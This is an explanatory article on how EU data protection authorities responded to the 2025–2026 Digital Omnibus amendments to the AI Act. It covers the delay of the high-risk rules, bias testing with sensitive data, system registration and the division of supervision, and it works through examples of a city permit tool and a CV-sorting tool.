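# Data protection authorities' response to the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

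## The two omnibus proposals and the authorities' opinions

The Digital Omnibus is a pair of legislative proposals that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025 to simplify the European Union's digital laws. One, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) (the "AI omnibus proposal"), proposed changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The other, the "data omnibus", would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the ePrivacy rules on electronic communications and several other data laws. The data protection authorities (DPAs), the independent national bodies that enforce the GDPR, responded through two EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which adopted a joint opinion on each proposal in early 2026. The changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026 through the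 European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) (the "AI omnibus"). The data omnibus is still under negotiation.

### What the AI Act and the GDPR regulate

The AI Act works largely like a product safety law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets rules for general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Those requirements concern data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness.

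The provider has to do most of the work, meaning the person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

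A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists uses where a bad decision can seriously damage someone's life, including biometrics, law enforcement, border control, education, employment and the courts. The hiring program is high-risk because employment is on this list. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. AI covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it is a product's safety component or the product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The AI omnibus narrowed this second category somewhat. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

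The GDPR, by contrast, regulates the use of information about identifiable people, whether or not AI is involved. An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of such data and has to respect the rights of the people concerned. By default, the GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data (the "special categories" of Article 9, such as ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation), because misuse can expose people to discrimination and other serious harm. There are exceptions, for example where the person gives explicit consent or where a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. An organisation therefore needs both a legal basis and an exception to use sensitive data.

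The AI Act and the GDPR apply side by side. The hiring program could meet every requirement of the AI Act and still break the GDPR, for example if the hospital gave it medical records that the hospital had no right to use. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact apart from a few provisions, one of which lets organisations use sensitive data to test AI for bias.

### Who the EDPB and the EDPS are

The EDPB is made up of the heads of the national DPAs and the EDPS, and its task is to ensure that the GDPR is applied consistently across member states. The EDPS supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and, under the AI Act, how they use AI systems.

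Under Article 42 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for the EU institutions, the Commission must consult the EDPS when a legislative proposal affects the protection of personal data. If the proposal is particularly important for data protection, the Commission may also consult the EDPB, and the two bodies then have up to eight weeks to write a joint opinion. The opinion is advisory, so Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can disregard it when they decide on the law.

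The Commission sent the AI omnibus proposal to the EDPB and the EDPS on 25 November 2025. They adopted their opinion on it, the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), on 20 January 2026. Their opinion on the data omnibus, the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), followed on 10 February.

### From proposal to law

The legislators had little time because most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a law postponing them had to be in force before then. According to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, the Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March, and two committees of Parliament adopted theirs on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. A working table dated 8 May, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the draft agreement beside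 the texts of the three institutions.

Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

The data omnibus proceeded separately and more slowly. It mostly amends laws that already apply, so legislators faced no comparable deadline. It is also broader than the AI omnibus. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a joint opinion that covers the GDPR, the parallel rules for EU institutions, the ePrivacy Directive and other data legislation.

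### The authorities' overall position

The EDPB and the EDPS supported the aim of the AI omnibus proposal but objected to particular changes. In paragraphs 4 and 5 of Joint Opinion 1/2026, they backed solving practical problems with the AI Act and reducing paperwork, provided that neither lowers the protection of fundamental rights. They added that the Commission was asking for further cuts to a text that was already a compromise, since the legislators had eased the Act's requirements while drafting it, for instance by exempting systems listed in Annex III that pose no significant risk.

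The authorities reviewed only the parts of the proposal that matter most for personal data (paragraph 3). They welcomed a plan for EU-level "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. They accepted in principle a wider use of sensitive data for bias testing, but wanted tighter limits. They opposed ending the duty to register some systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and wanted a clearer division of responsibilities between supervisors. In the EDPB's press release of 21 January, its chair, Anu Talus, insisted that data protection authorities keep a central role wherever AI involves personal data.

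The Commission also wanted to extend some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that class. The authorities questioned this in paragraphs 22 to 24, arguing that headcount is a poor guide to harm because a small company can sell an AI system that affects a very large number of people. The legislators extended the relief despite this objection.

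These objections stem from a disagreement about how much the proposal would change. The European Commission described its amendments as technical and expected them not to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights. It did no impact assessment because, it said, there were no real policy options to compare. Niestadt points out that not all stakeholders accepted this, and that the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between options. The Commission clearly had a choice about at least the timing of the high-risk rules.

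### The delay of the high-risk rules

The Commission wanted the delay because preparations for the high-risk rules were late. Member states had been slow to name the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that assess certain systems before sale. Harmonised standards were also missing. These are technical specifications from the European standards organisations, and a provider that follows them can presume it meets the legal requirements they cover. Without them, a provider has to work out alone what counts as adequate human oversight, for example, and the Commission expected costs to rise so much that the original date was no longer justified.

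Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules would start to apply a set time after the Commission decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. They would apply by a final date even if that decision came late or never.

| High-risk systems | Original AI Act | AI omnibus proposal | AI omnibus as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (such as hiring or education) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
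| Annex I (such as medical devices or toys) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

For example, if the Commission had taken its decision on 1 December 2026, the rules for hiring software would have applied from 1 June 2027 and those for medical devices from 1 December 2027.

The authorities conceded that some of the reasons for the delay were at least partly objective and not fully under the Commission's control (paragraph 50). They were still "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights while the technology was changing so fast. They also asked whether a movable date would undermine legal certainty. That is a fair question about a measure meant to simplify the rules, because companies cannot plan compliance around a decision that has no scheduled date.

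The EDPB and the EDPS pointed out in paragraph 49 that the delay would let more systems permanently escape the high-risk rules. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the cut-off can also keep selling units of the same type and model. A hiring program that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale in an unchanged design for years without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, although the GDPR would still apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The EDPB and the EDPS had already objected to an exemption for existing systems in their 2021 opinion on the original AI Act.

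The authorities asked the legislators to consider keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as those on transparency (paragraph 51). They also asked everyone involved, especially the Commission, to work to keep any delay short (paragraph 52).

Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which both had favoured before their negotiations began. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, also asked for fixed dates, while SMEunited, which represents smaller firms, wanted the rules to start only once the standards were ready. Fixed dates remove the uncertainty that the authorities had criticised. But the legislators picked the latest dates that the Commission had proposed, so the rules will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner. The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I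 systems.

The request to keep some of the original dates failed. The AI omnibus postpones all three relevant sections of the Act, including the duty of providers of high-risk systems to give deployers information, except for a provision on Commission guidelines. On keeping the delay short, the European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 40 that the Commission should have the supporting material ready in good time. However, a recital explains a law without creating a duty, and the new dates apply even if the standards are not ready.

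A separate transparency rule requires AI-generated images, sound, video and text to be marked so that software can detect them. It was never part of the high-risk package, and its start date remained 2 August 2026. For generators already on the market by then, the Commission had proposed six extra months and Parliament's committees three. The law gave them four, until 2 December 2026.

### Staff AI literacy

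AI literacy is the knowledge people need to work with AI systems sensibly and recognise their risks. The original Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of it among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, as the law firm William Fry sets out in its comparison of the texts, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). The duty covered every AI system, high-risk or not, including a chatbot that an accounting office's employees use to draft letters. The duty had applied since 2 February 2025, so the Commission was proposing to withdraw an obligation that companies already had.

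Under the proposal, the Commission and the member states would "encourage" companies to train their staff rather than require them to. The Commission argued that a single duty for all kinds of organisations was ineffective and burdened smaller firms in particular. Separate training duties for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. Niestadt cites Commission estimates that this change would save €222.75 million a year, more than half of the proposal's total savings of up to €429.5 million.

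The EDPB and EDPS wanted to keep companies' AI literacy duty (paragraphs 42 to 46). They argued that people who build AI, use it or decide about its use need to be able to question it, and that staff who lack that ability are less likely to notice when a system infringes someone's rights or breaks data protection rules. In their view, mere encouragement would defeat the duty's purpose. They said the Commission and regulators could issue guidance if companies found the duty too vague, and that legislators who wanted public authorities to encourage AI literacy could add this without replacing the companies' duty.

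The adopted Article 4 follows the structure of that last suggestion but weakens the obligation. Providers and deployers still have a duty, but it is now to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission and the member states must support these efforts. A company that offers its staff a suitable course and keeps the material up to date has a good case that it complies, whereas under the old wording it also had to ask whether the staff had learned enough.

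The European Parliament and Council gave much the same reasons as the Commission, but in recital 8 they objected only to "stringent" obligations, whereas the Commission had objected to any uniform obligation. They also kept the Commission's remark that literacy should be a priority regardless of legal obligations and penalties, even though the law retains the obligation. It is still unclear how much effort the new wording requires. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, must recommend common objectives for the Commission and national governments.

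## Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

An organisation often cannot tell whether an AI system treats ethnic groups differently unless it knows the ethnicity of the people the system assesses. But ethnicity is sensitive data, and the GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception for bias testing that only providers of high-risk systems could use. The AI omnibus opened it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models.

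### Why a bias test can require sensitive data

Removing ethnicity from a system's data does not stop the system from discriminating, because other details can act as proxies for it. If ethnic groups live in different districts, for example, a system that scores people by postcode also scores them partly by ethnicity.

In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the legal scholar van Bekkum (2024) illustrates the problem with an agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents get less money, so some register a false address. The agency uses an AI system to pick out likely fraudsters by their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. None of these factors reveals ethnicity, but if students from one ethnic group tend to live closer to their parents, the system may flag them more often. The agency can find out only by comparing the three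 factors with the students' ethnicity. The example is fictional, but van Bekkum based it on an audit of a real system at the Dutch student finance agency.

He argues that public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not be enough, because they describe everyone in a district and not just the students who received grants. A system that relies on thousands of patterns instead of three factors is harder to test, and the tester still needs the sensitive data.

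Some bias tests don't require sensitive data. EU non-discrimination directives protect six characteristics, and the GDPR treats four of them as sensitive: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, are ordinary personal data, so an employer can compare a hiring program's results for men and women without relying on an exception for sensitive data.

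For the other four, the employer could ask for explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. For instance, a job applicant may feel unable to refuse. The exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires an EU or national law that is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains specific safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed bias testing in this way. Article 10(5) of the AI Act filled this gap for high-risk systems, and the new Article 4a has replaced it.

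### The original, proposed and adopted rules

| | Original Article 10(5) | Article 4a as proposed | Article 4a as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Legal test | Strictly necessary | "Necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else | Strictly necessary for everyone |
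| Biases covered | Those that providers of high-risk systems must look for | The same, by a cross-reference | The same, with the three kinds of harm spelled out for everyone else |
| Duty to look for bias | Yes, under Article 10(2) | Yes for providers of high-risk systems, unclear for everyone else | Yes for providers of high-risk systems, none under Article 4a for everyone else |

The detailed safeguards, such as limits on access and a duty to delete the data, moved from Article 10(5) to Article 4a almost word for word. The dispute was about who should be able to use the exception and how strong a reason they should need.

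Neither article defines "strictly necessary", but convenience is harder to justify under that phrase than under "necessary" alone. If data about 3,000 people would reveal a bias, an organisation can hardly call it strictly necessary to use data about 10,000 because it already has the data.

### What the authorities advised

The EDPB and EDPS weighed the risks that a bias test creates for the people whose data it uses against the harm that undetected bias can cause to everyone the system later assesses (paragraph 9). They also accepted that no list of high-risk uses can capture every system that might seriously affect people (paragraph 10). But they worried that a broad exception would invite abuse, so they asked for several limits.

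The data protection authorities wanted strict necessity restored for all users of the exception (paragraph 12), and the legislators agreed. The Council had already restored it in its negotiating position, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The parliamentary committees' *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (European Parliament, 2026) restored "strictly" only for providers of high-risk systems and kept "necessary" for everyone else, even though its draft recital referred to strict necessity.

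The authorities also asked that the wider exception cover only biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, negatively affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits (paragraph 13). The Commission's text had only referred to the purposes of the high-risk rule. The committees added these three kinds of harm to their version, and the adopted Article 4a(2) includes them.

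The legislators were less strict than the authorities wanted about how serious the harm must be. In paragraph 11, the authorities had asked to limit the exception for systems that are not high-risk to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". Article 4a requires harm to be likely but sets no threshold for how serious it must be, so a bias that is very likely to cause a small disadvantage could qualify. The final article also omits the word "proportionate", which the Commission had proposed for these systems. A DPA could still argue that a trivial bias does not make the use of health records strictly necessary, but it would have to do so case by case.

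The authorities had criticised the Commission for giving no examples of systems outside the high-risk category where bias would justify using sensitive data, and wanted a recital to name some (paragraph 14). The European Parliament and Council give only one in recital 9: tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can in effect shut some groups out of public services. This example helps a city or a licensing agency but is little use to the developer of a general-purpose model, or to a shop whose chatbot answers customers. The recital also explains that deployers of high-risk systems need the exception because their own actions can introduce bias.

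Finally, the authorities found the proposed wording unclear (paragraph 15). It said that the rule for high-risk providers "may apply" to others, which could mean that those others were allowed to look for bias or were required to. The adopted text clarifies that the wider exception creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. A shop can therefore test its chatbot for bias, but Article 4a does not require it to. Non-discrimination law applies to the shop either way.

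### Start date and relationship to the GDPR

Organisations have been able to rely on Article 4a since the AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The old exception was part of Article 10, one of the postponed high-risk rules. If it had stayed there, providers could not have used it until they had to comply with that article. According to Recital 9, the exception applies earlier so that providers can find and correct bias while they prepare.

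Article 4a is the EU law that Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires, so an organisation that meets its conditions does not need explicit consent. Article 4a lifts only the ban on using sensitive data. The EDPB and EDPS stressed in paragraph 16 that all the GDPR's other conditions still apply. For example, an organisation still has to tell people how it uses their data. They also stressed there that DPAs are the main supervisors of this use.

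### A worked example

Suppose a city uses an AI tool to flag suspicious applications for street-trading permits. City staff then examine the flagged applications by hand, which delays those permits by several weeks. Over a year, the city confirms that 10,000 applications were honest. The table shows how many of these the tool had wrongly flagged.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
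| Honest applications | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 240 | 480 | 720 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 12% | 6% | 7.2% |

Without ethnicity data, the city can see the overall error rate of 7.2%, but not that an honest applicant from group A is twice as likely to face a delay as one from group B. If the error rate had been 6% for both groups, the tool would have wrongly flagged 120 people in group A instead of 240.

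To investigate, the city has to work through the conditions of Article 4a as adopted.

The city bought the tool from a software company, so the city is the deployer and the company is the provider. Both can rely on the exception in Article 4a, but a university researcher who neither provides nor uses the tool could not. Before relying on the exception, the city should check whether the tool is high-risk, because Annex III covers some systems that decide who gets public services. If it is, the company must look for bias once the high-risk rules apply. This example assumes that the tool is not high-risk.

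**Which harm is likely?** The city has to explain why a bias in the tool would probably cause one of the three kinds of harm. Here, honest traders could lose weeks of income because of their ethnicity, which could amount to illegal discrimination. A city that only wanted to know which ethnic groups like the design of its permit website would fail this step. The city does not have to prove that the tool is biased before testing it, since the law refers to "possible biases". The law also highlights systems whose results influence their future inputs. If staff examine more applications from group A, they will find more fraud there, and a tool that learns from those findings may flag the group even more often.

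Before using ethnicity data, the city must consider alternatives, including synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and anonymised data. Postcode statistics describe residents in general, not permit applicants. Synthetic records made from the city's files would lack ethnicity because the files do not contain it. If the city already had an anonymised table showing errors by ethnic group, it would have to use that instead.

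The city must also limit how much data it collects. A random sample of 3,000 honest applicants would contain about 600 people from group A and 2,400 from group B. With error rates of 12% and 6%, the city could estimate the gap of 6 percentage points to within about 3 points either way with 95% confidence, which is enough to show that the gap is real. With a sample of 300, the margin would be about 9 points, and the city could miss the gap. If the city collected everyone's ethnicity without considering a sample, it would struggle to show that this was strictly necessary. It could also have trouble getting the data, since Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but does not oblige anyone to supply it.

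**Are the data secure?** The city needs up-to-date security, technical limits on reuse and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere). Only authorised people bound to confidentiality may see the data, and the city must document their access. It could let three analysts work in a separate system that logs each time they access the data. If it added an ethnicity column to the ordinary permit files, caseworkers could see it while deciding on applications, and a later version of the tool might be trained on it.

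The city may not give other parties the sensitive data or access to it. It can tell the software company that the error rates were 12% and 6%, but it cannot send the individual records. This restriction is a practical reason to include deployers in the exception, since they often hold the data that a test requires. The rule is less clear about contractors, because Article 4a refers to "other parties" without defining them, while the GDPR's term "third party" excludes a firm that handles data on an organisation's behalf. A city that hires an outside auditor should settle whether the auditor is an "other party" before it shares anything.

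The city must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Suppose it sets a retention period of six months. After two months, the analysts find that the time an applicant has spent at their current address is a strong proxy for ethnicity. The company removes that factor, and a new test at four months shows error rates of 6.5% and 6%. If the city considers the bias corrected, it must delete the data then, without waiting for the six months to end. It can't keep the data for next year's test, even though an update could bring the bias back. It would have to justify a new collection.

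Deciding whether a bias has been corrected takes judgement. Van Bekkum points out that experts disagree about how much weight providers should give to numerical measures of fairness. A difference in error rates is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

The city must explain in its GDPR records why it was strictly necessary to use sensitive data and why other data would not have worked. A good entry would describe the possible harm, the problem with postcode statistics and the calculation behind the sample of 3,000. Writing only "to ensure fairness" would not be enough, because it gives neither reason.

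### The objection that sensitive data will become routine

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the wider exception. Its *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) agrees that detecting bias matters but warns against using it to "normalise the presence of highly sensitive data in AI pipelines". *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, develops the argument. It also warns about the combined effect with the data omnibus, which could add an exception for sensitive data left in AI datasets.

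EDRi is concerned that pseudonymisation gives weak protection when records contain many details, because AI tools can help identify the people behind them. In the permit example, a record of a 58-year-old flower seller in a particular district could point to one person even without a name. This is a good reason not to rely on pseudonymisation alone. Article 4a also limits access and requires deletion, but those measures only work if the organisation takes them seriously.

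Disability groups have a particular stake in correcting bias, since biased systems can deny disabled people jobs, benefits or care. Yet the European Disability Forum (EDF) also objects to the rule in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026), arguing that organisations would largely decide for themselves when they need sensitive data and whether they have respected the limits. It notes that such data can be very personal, such as recordings of a person's face while signing or of unusual speech. It fears that companies will use the data to improve products without giving people a real choice or fair payment.

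EDF reports similar warnings from European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked the legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a. The adopted article does not exclude this data.

The argument for the exception is that undetected bias also harms people, often without their knowledge. In the permit example, the city uses data about 3,000 people for four months, under strict controls. If it does nothing, about 120 more honest traders from group A will face delays each year than if their error rate matched group B's. Van Bekkum's analysis supports the claim that the city needs ethnicity data to discover this disparity. EDF's own warning that synthetic data can reproduce the biases and gaps of real data also supports the exception, because it means artificial records will sometimes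 be a poor substitute.

This argument is weaker for some of the systems that the AI omnibus added. The developer of a chatbot that assesses CVs can invent CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. If such a test is good enough, Article 4a does not allow the developer to use real people's sensitive data. The exception should therefore stay narrow in practice if organisations apply its first condition honestly.

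The most serious part of the objection concerns oversight. EDRi describes an "oversight gap" for systems that are not high-risk, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to them. The GDPR still covers those systems, so the gap is smaller than this suggests. But Article 4a does not require an organisation to notify a DPA before it starts a test. The organisation keeps the written justification in its own records, and a DPA will normally see it only by asking for it.

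## Registering a system and dealing with its supervisors

A provider whose AI system belongs to a field listed in Annex III may conclude that the system is not high-risk and avoid the AI Act's strictest requirements. The original Act required such a provider to document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the database entry, the data protection authorities objected, and the legislators kept a shorter version of it. The authorities also wanted clearer boundaries between the bodies that supervise AI, but got them only in part.

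### When an Annex III system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow recital 53.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
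| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Polishing a text that someone has already written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating documents that a person will then assess |

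A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Under the GDPR, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without needing an authority's approval. Under Article 6(4), it must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and give that documentation to national competent authorities on request. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the system in the EU database. Anyone can read these entries, except those for law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a restricted section.

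The AI omnibus postponed Article 6 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but did not mention Article 49. Since a provider registers under Article 49(2) only after reaching a conclusion under Article 6(3), the duty to register probably starts on that date too.

### The dispute over registration

The AI omnibus proposal would have kept the documented assessment but abolished the registration, which the European Commission considered an excessive burden for these systems. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster welcomed the change as a relief for "a vast number of businesses".

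The official estimate was much lower. According to a footnote in Joint Opinion 1/2026, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that at most 1,485 companies would save €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total.

The EDPB and EDPS called these savings negligible and wanted to keep the registration requirement (paragraphs 17 to 21). They argued that a public entry lets people see why a provider considers its system harmless, and lets deployers check the system before they use it. A provider that publishes poor reasons also risks its reputation. Authorities learn about the system before it reaches the market and can ask for the full assessment, which they would often not know existed without the register.

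The authorities also warned that abolishing registration would encourage providers to claim the exemption uncritically. This is plausible, because meeting the high-risk requirements is likely to cost far more than €100, and a provider that wrongly claimed the exemption would leave no public trace. Honest providers can also make mistakes, and the authorities cited work by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on how people interpret the rules differently.

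Providers can make false claims when they register a system, because they write the entry themselves and nobody has to check it before publication. The value of registration depends on whether authorities, buyers and journalists read the database. But Article 80 of the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities use the database to choose which systems to check, and a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk requirements can be fined. At €148,500 a year, registration seems a cheap way to make enforcement easier.

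### What the public can still see

The European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register. In recital 22, they described registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. To simplify it, they deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which lists what a registration entry must contain.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the full wording of both points. Point 7 required a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not to be high-risk. Point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was available.

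Because point 6 remains, the public can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but no longer why the provider thinks the system meets it. Losing that explanation removes much of the public scrutiny that the authorities wanted to preserve. It also saves providers very little work, since they must write down their reasons for the Article 6(4) assessment anyway. Without point 9, a national authority or consumer group will find it harder to identify the systems on sale in its own country.

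The change makes less difference for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, because their restricted entries under Article 49(4) never included the condition or the grounds.

### A worked example: sorting CVs

Suppose a software company plans to launch a CV-sorting tool in January 2028. A hospital receives all its job applications at one email address. The tool files each application in the folder for the right vacancy, and a recruiter then reads them all.

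The company starts with Annex III, which covers systems that analyse or filter job applications, so the tool is high-risk unless the exemption applies. The company then checks for profiling, which the tool probably doesn't do because it matches applications to vacancies without evaluating the applicants. Sorting documents into folders is also a narrow procedural task, which satisfies the exemption's first condition.

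The written assessment should name that condition and give evidence that the tool meets it. If the tool misfiles 1% of 5,000 applications a year, 50 people could lose their chance of a job without knowing why. The company could reduce this risk by sending unclear applications to a recruiter, and it should record how often the tool made mistakes in tests. Without such evidence, the company would struggle to convince an authority that the risk is insignificant.

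The company then registers the tool. The table shows what it would enter under the original rules and which parts the AI omnibus deleted.

| Point in Section B | Information | Entry for the CV tool | Still required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Contact details of the provider and any representatives | The company's name and address | Yes |
| 4 | Trade name or other reference | CV sorter, version 1 | Yes |
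| 5 | Intended purpose | Files job applications by vacancy | Yes |
| 6 | Condition under Article 6(3) | Narrow procedural task | Yes |
| 7 | Summary of the grounds | Does not evaluate applicants; a recruiter reads every application | No |
| 8 | Status | On the market | Yes |
| 9 | Member states | Austria, Germany and Italy | No |

A hospital that is considering the tool can find this entry, but has to ask the company for its reasoning. The company could refuse, because Article 6(4) requires it to give the assessment only to national competent authorities.

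If an update makes the tool rank the applicants in each folder by how well they suit the job, the tool becomes high-risk. Ranking them this way evaluates their likely performance at work, which is profiling. The company can't argue that the ranking merely prepares for the recruiter's decision. It has to meet the high-risk requirements and submit the longer entry that Section A of Annex VIII prescribes.

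A dishonest company might keep the old entry and describe the tool vaguely as one that "organises applications". Under the original rules, it would also have had to publish a reason, and an evasive reason could have alerted a buyer or an authority.

A feature that marks CVs lacking a required nursing licence is harder to classify. It checks a formal fact, but it also helps decide who is suitable, and a recruiter may never open the marked CVs. The company would be safer treating this version as high-risk.

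### Who supervises what

The company and the hospital may have to deal with several supervisors because the AI Act and the GDPR have separate enforcement systems. The AI Act also divides its own supervision by type of system and user.

| Subject | Main supervisor |
|---|---|
| AI Act: most systems | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act: high-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes | The DPA, or another authority that meets the same conditions |
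| AI Act: certain systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| AI Act: systems of EU institutions | EDPS |
| Use of personal data, with or without AI | The DPA, or the EDPS for EU institutions |

A member state can also make its DPA the market surveillance authority for other systems. The same body then enforces both laws, but its powers under each remain separate.

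The EDPB and EDPS wanted the AI omnibus to leave the DPAs' independence and existing powers intact (paragraph 38), and the legislators agreed. Article 2(7) of the AI Act still preserves the GDPR with few exceptions, and the new Article 77 expressly protects the powers and independence of authorities that enforce fundamental rights.

### Requests for information

Article 77 of the AI Act originally let DPAs, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights ask a provider or deployer directly for documents it produced under the Act. The Commission wanted these authorities to go through the market surveillance authority instead, so that companies would deal with a single contact point.

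The data protection authorities welcomed the idea of a single contact point, but feared that having to go through it could slow investigations down (paragraph 36). They asked that market surveillance authorities pass on requests without judging whether they were necessary or proportionate (paragraph 37), and supply the information without undue delay, including across borders (paragraph 39).

The European Parliament and Council adopted the indirect route with some of these safeguards. In recital 36, they wrote that market surveillance authorities should respond without undue delay, and that DPAs and similar bodies keep any power they have to request information directly. The two groups of authorities must also assist each other. But the legislators set no fixed deadline for responses and no detailed procedure for cross-border requests.

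The legislators also did not rule out a check on whether a request is necessary. Article 77 grants access only where an authority needs the information for its work, and the market surveillance authority's duty to provide it is subject to the conditions in that Article. The market surveillance authority could therefore argue that it may check this need before passing a request on.

Suppose a rejected applicant in the CV example complains to the DPA. The DPA can use its GDPR powers to question the hospital, which decides how to use the applicants' data. But those powers cover organisations that control personal data or process it on another's behalf, so they may not apply to the software company if the tool runs entirely on the hospital's computers. The DPA may then have to go through the market surveillance authority to obtain the company's Article 6(4) assessment. The new Article 77 helps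 because it is not limited to high-risk systems.

### EU-level sandboxes and the AI Board

The original Act provided for national sandboxes for testing AI systems under supervision and allowed the EDPS to set one up for EU institutions. The AI omnibus also lets the AI Office set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises.

The EDPB and EDPS supported the new sandbox but pointed out that the proposal did not guarantee DPAs a role in it, whereas the Act already did so for national sandboxes (paragraph 26). A company has a strong interest in knowing which DPA is involved, because Article 57(12) of the Act can protect it from GDPR fines if a DPA helps to supervise its system in a sandbox and gives guidance on complying with the GDPR.

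The legislators largely met the request for DPA involvement. Under Article 57(10), the authority that runs a sandbox must involve the competent DPA in supervising personal data. Article 57(3a) applies such duties to the AI Office "where relevant". Under recital 25, the competent authorities should take part when a system in a sandbox processes personal data.

However, the authorities had also wanted the Act itself to specify which DPA is competent and how this fits with the GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases (paragraph 27). The legislators left the details to later Commission rules, which must cover the involvement of DPAs. If a French company used an EU-level sandbox to test a voice assistant on recordings of customers in France, Spain and Poland, the French DPA would normally lead under the GDPR. But the AI Act does not specify whether the French DPA's guidance in the sandbox would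 also prevent fines based on objections from the Spanish or Polish DPA.

The EDPB could have helped to coordinate such cases, and the authorities asked for it to have a formal advisory role (paragraph 28), but Article 57 does not give it one. The authorities also welcomed a proposed duty for national authorities to support joint sandboxes (paragraph 30), but the adopted Article 57(14) makes this support optional.

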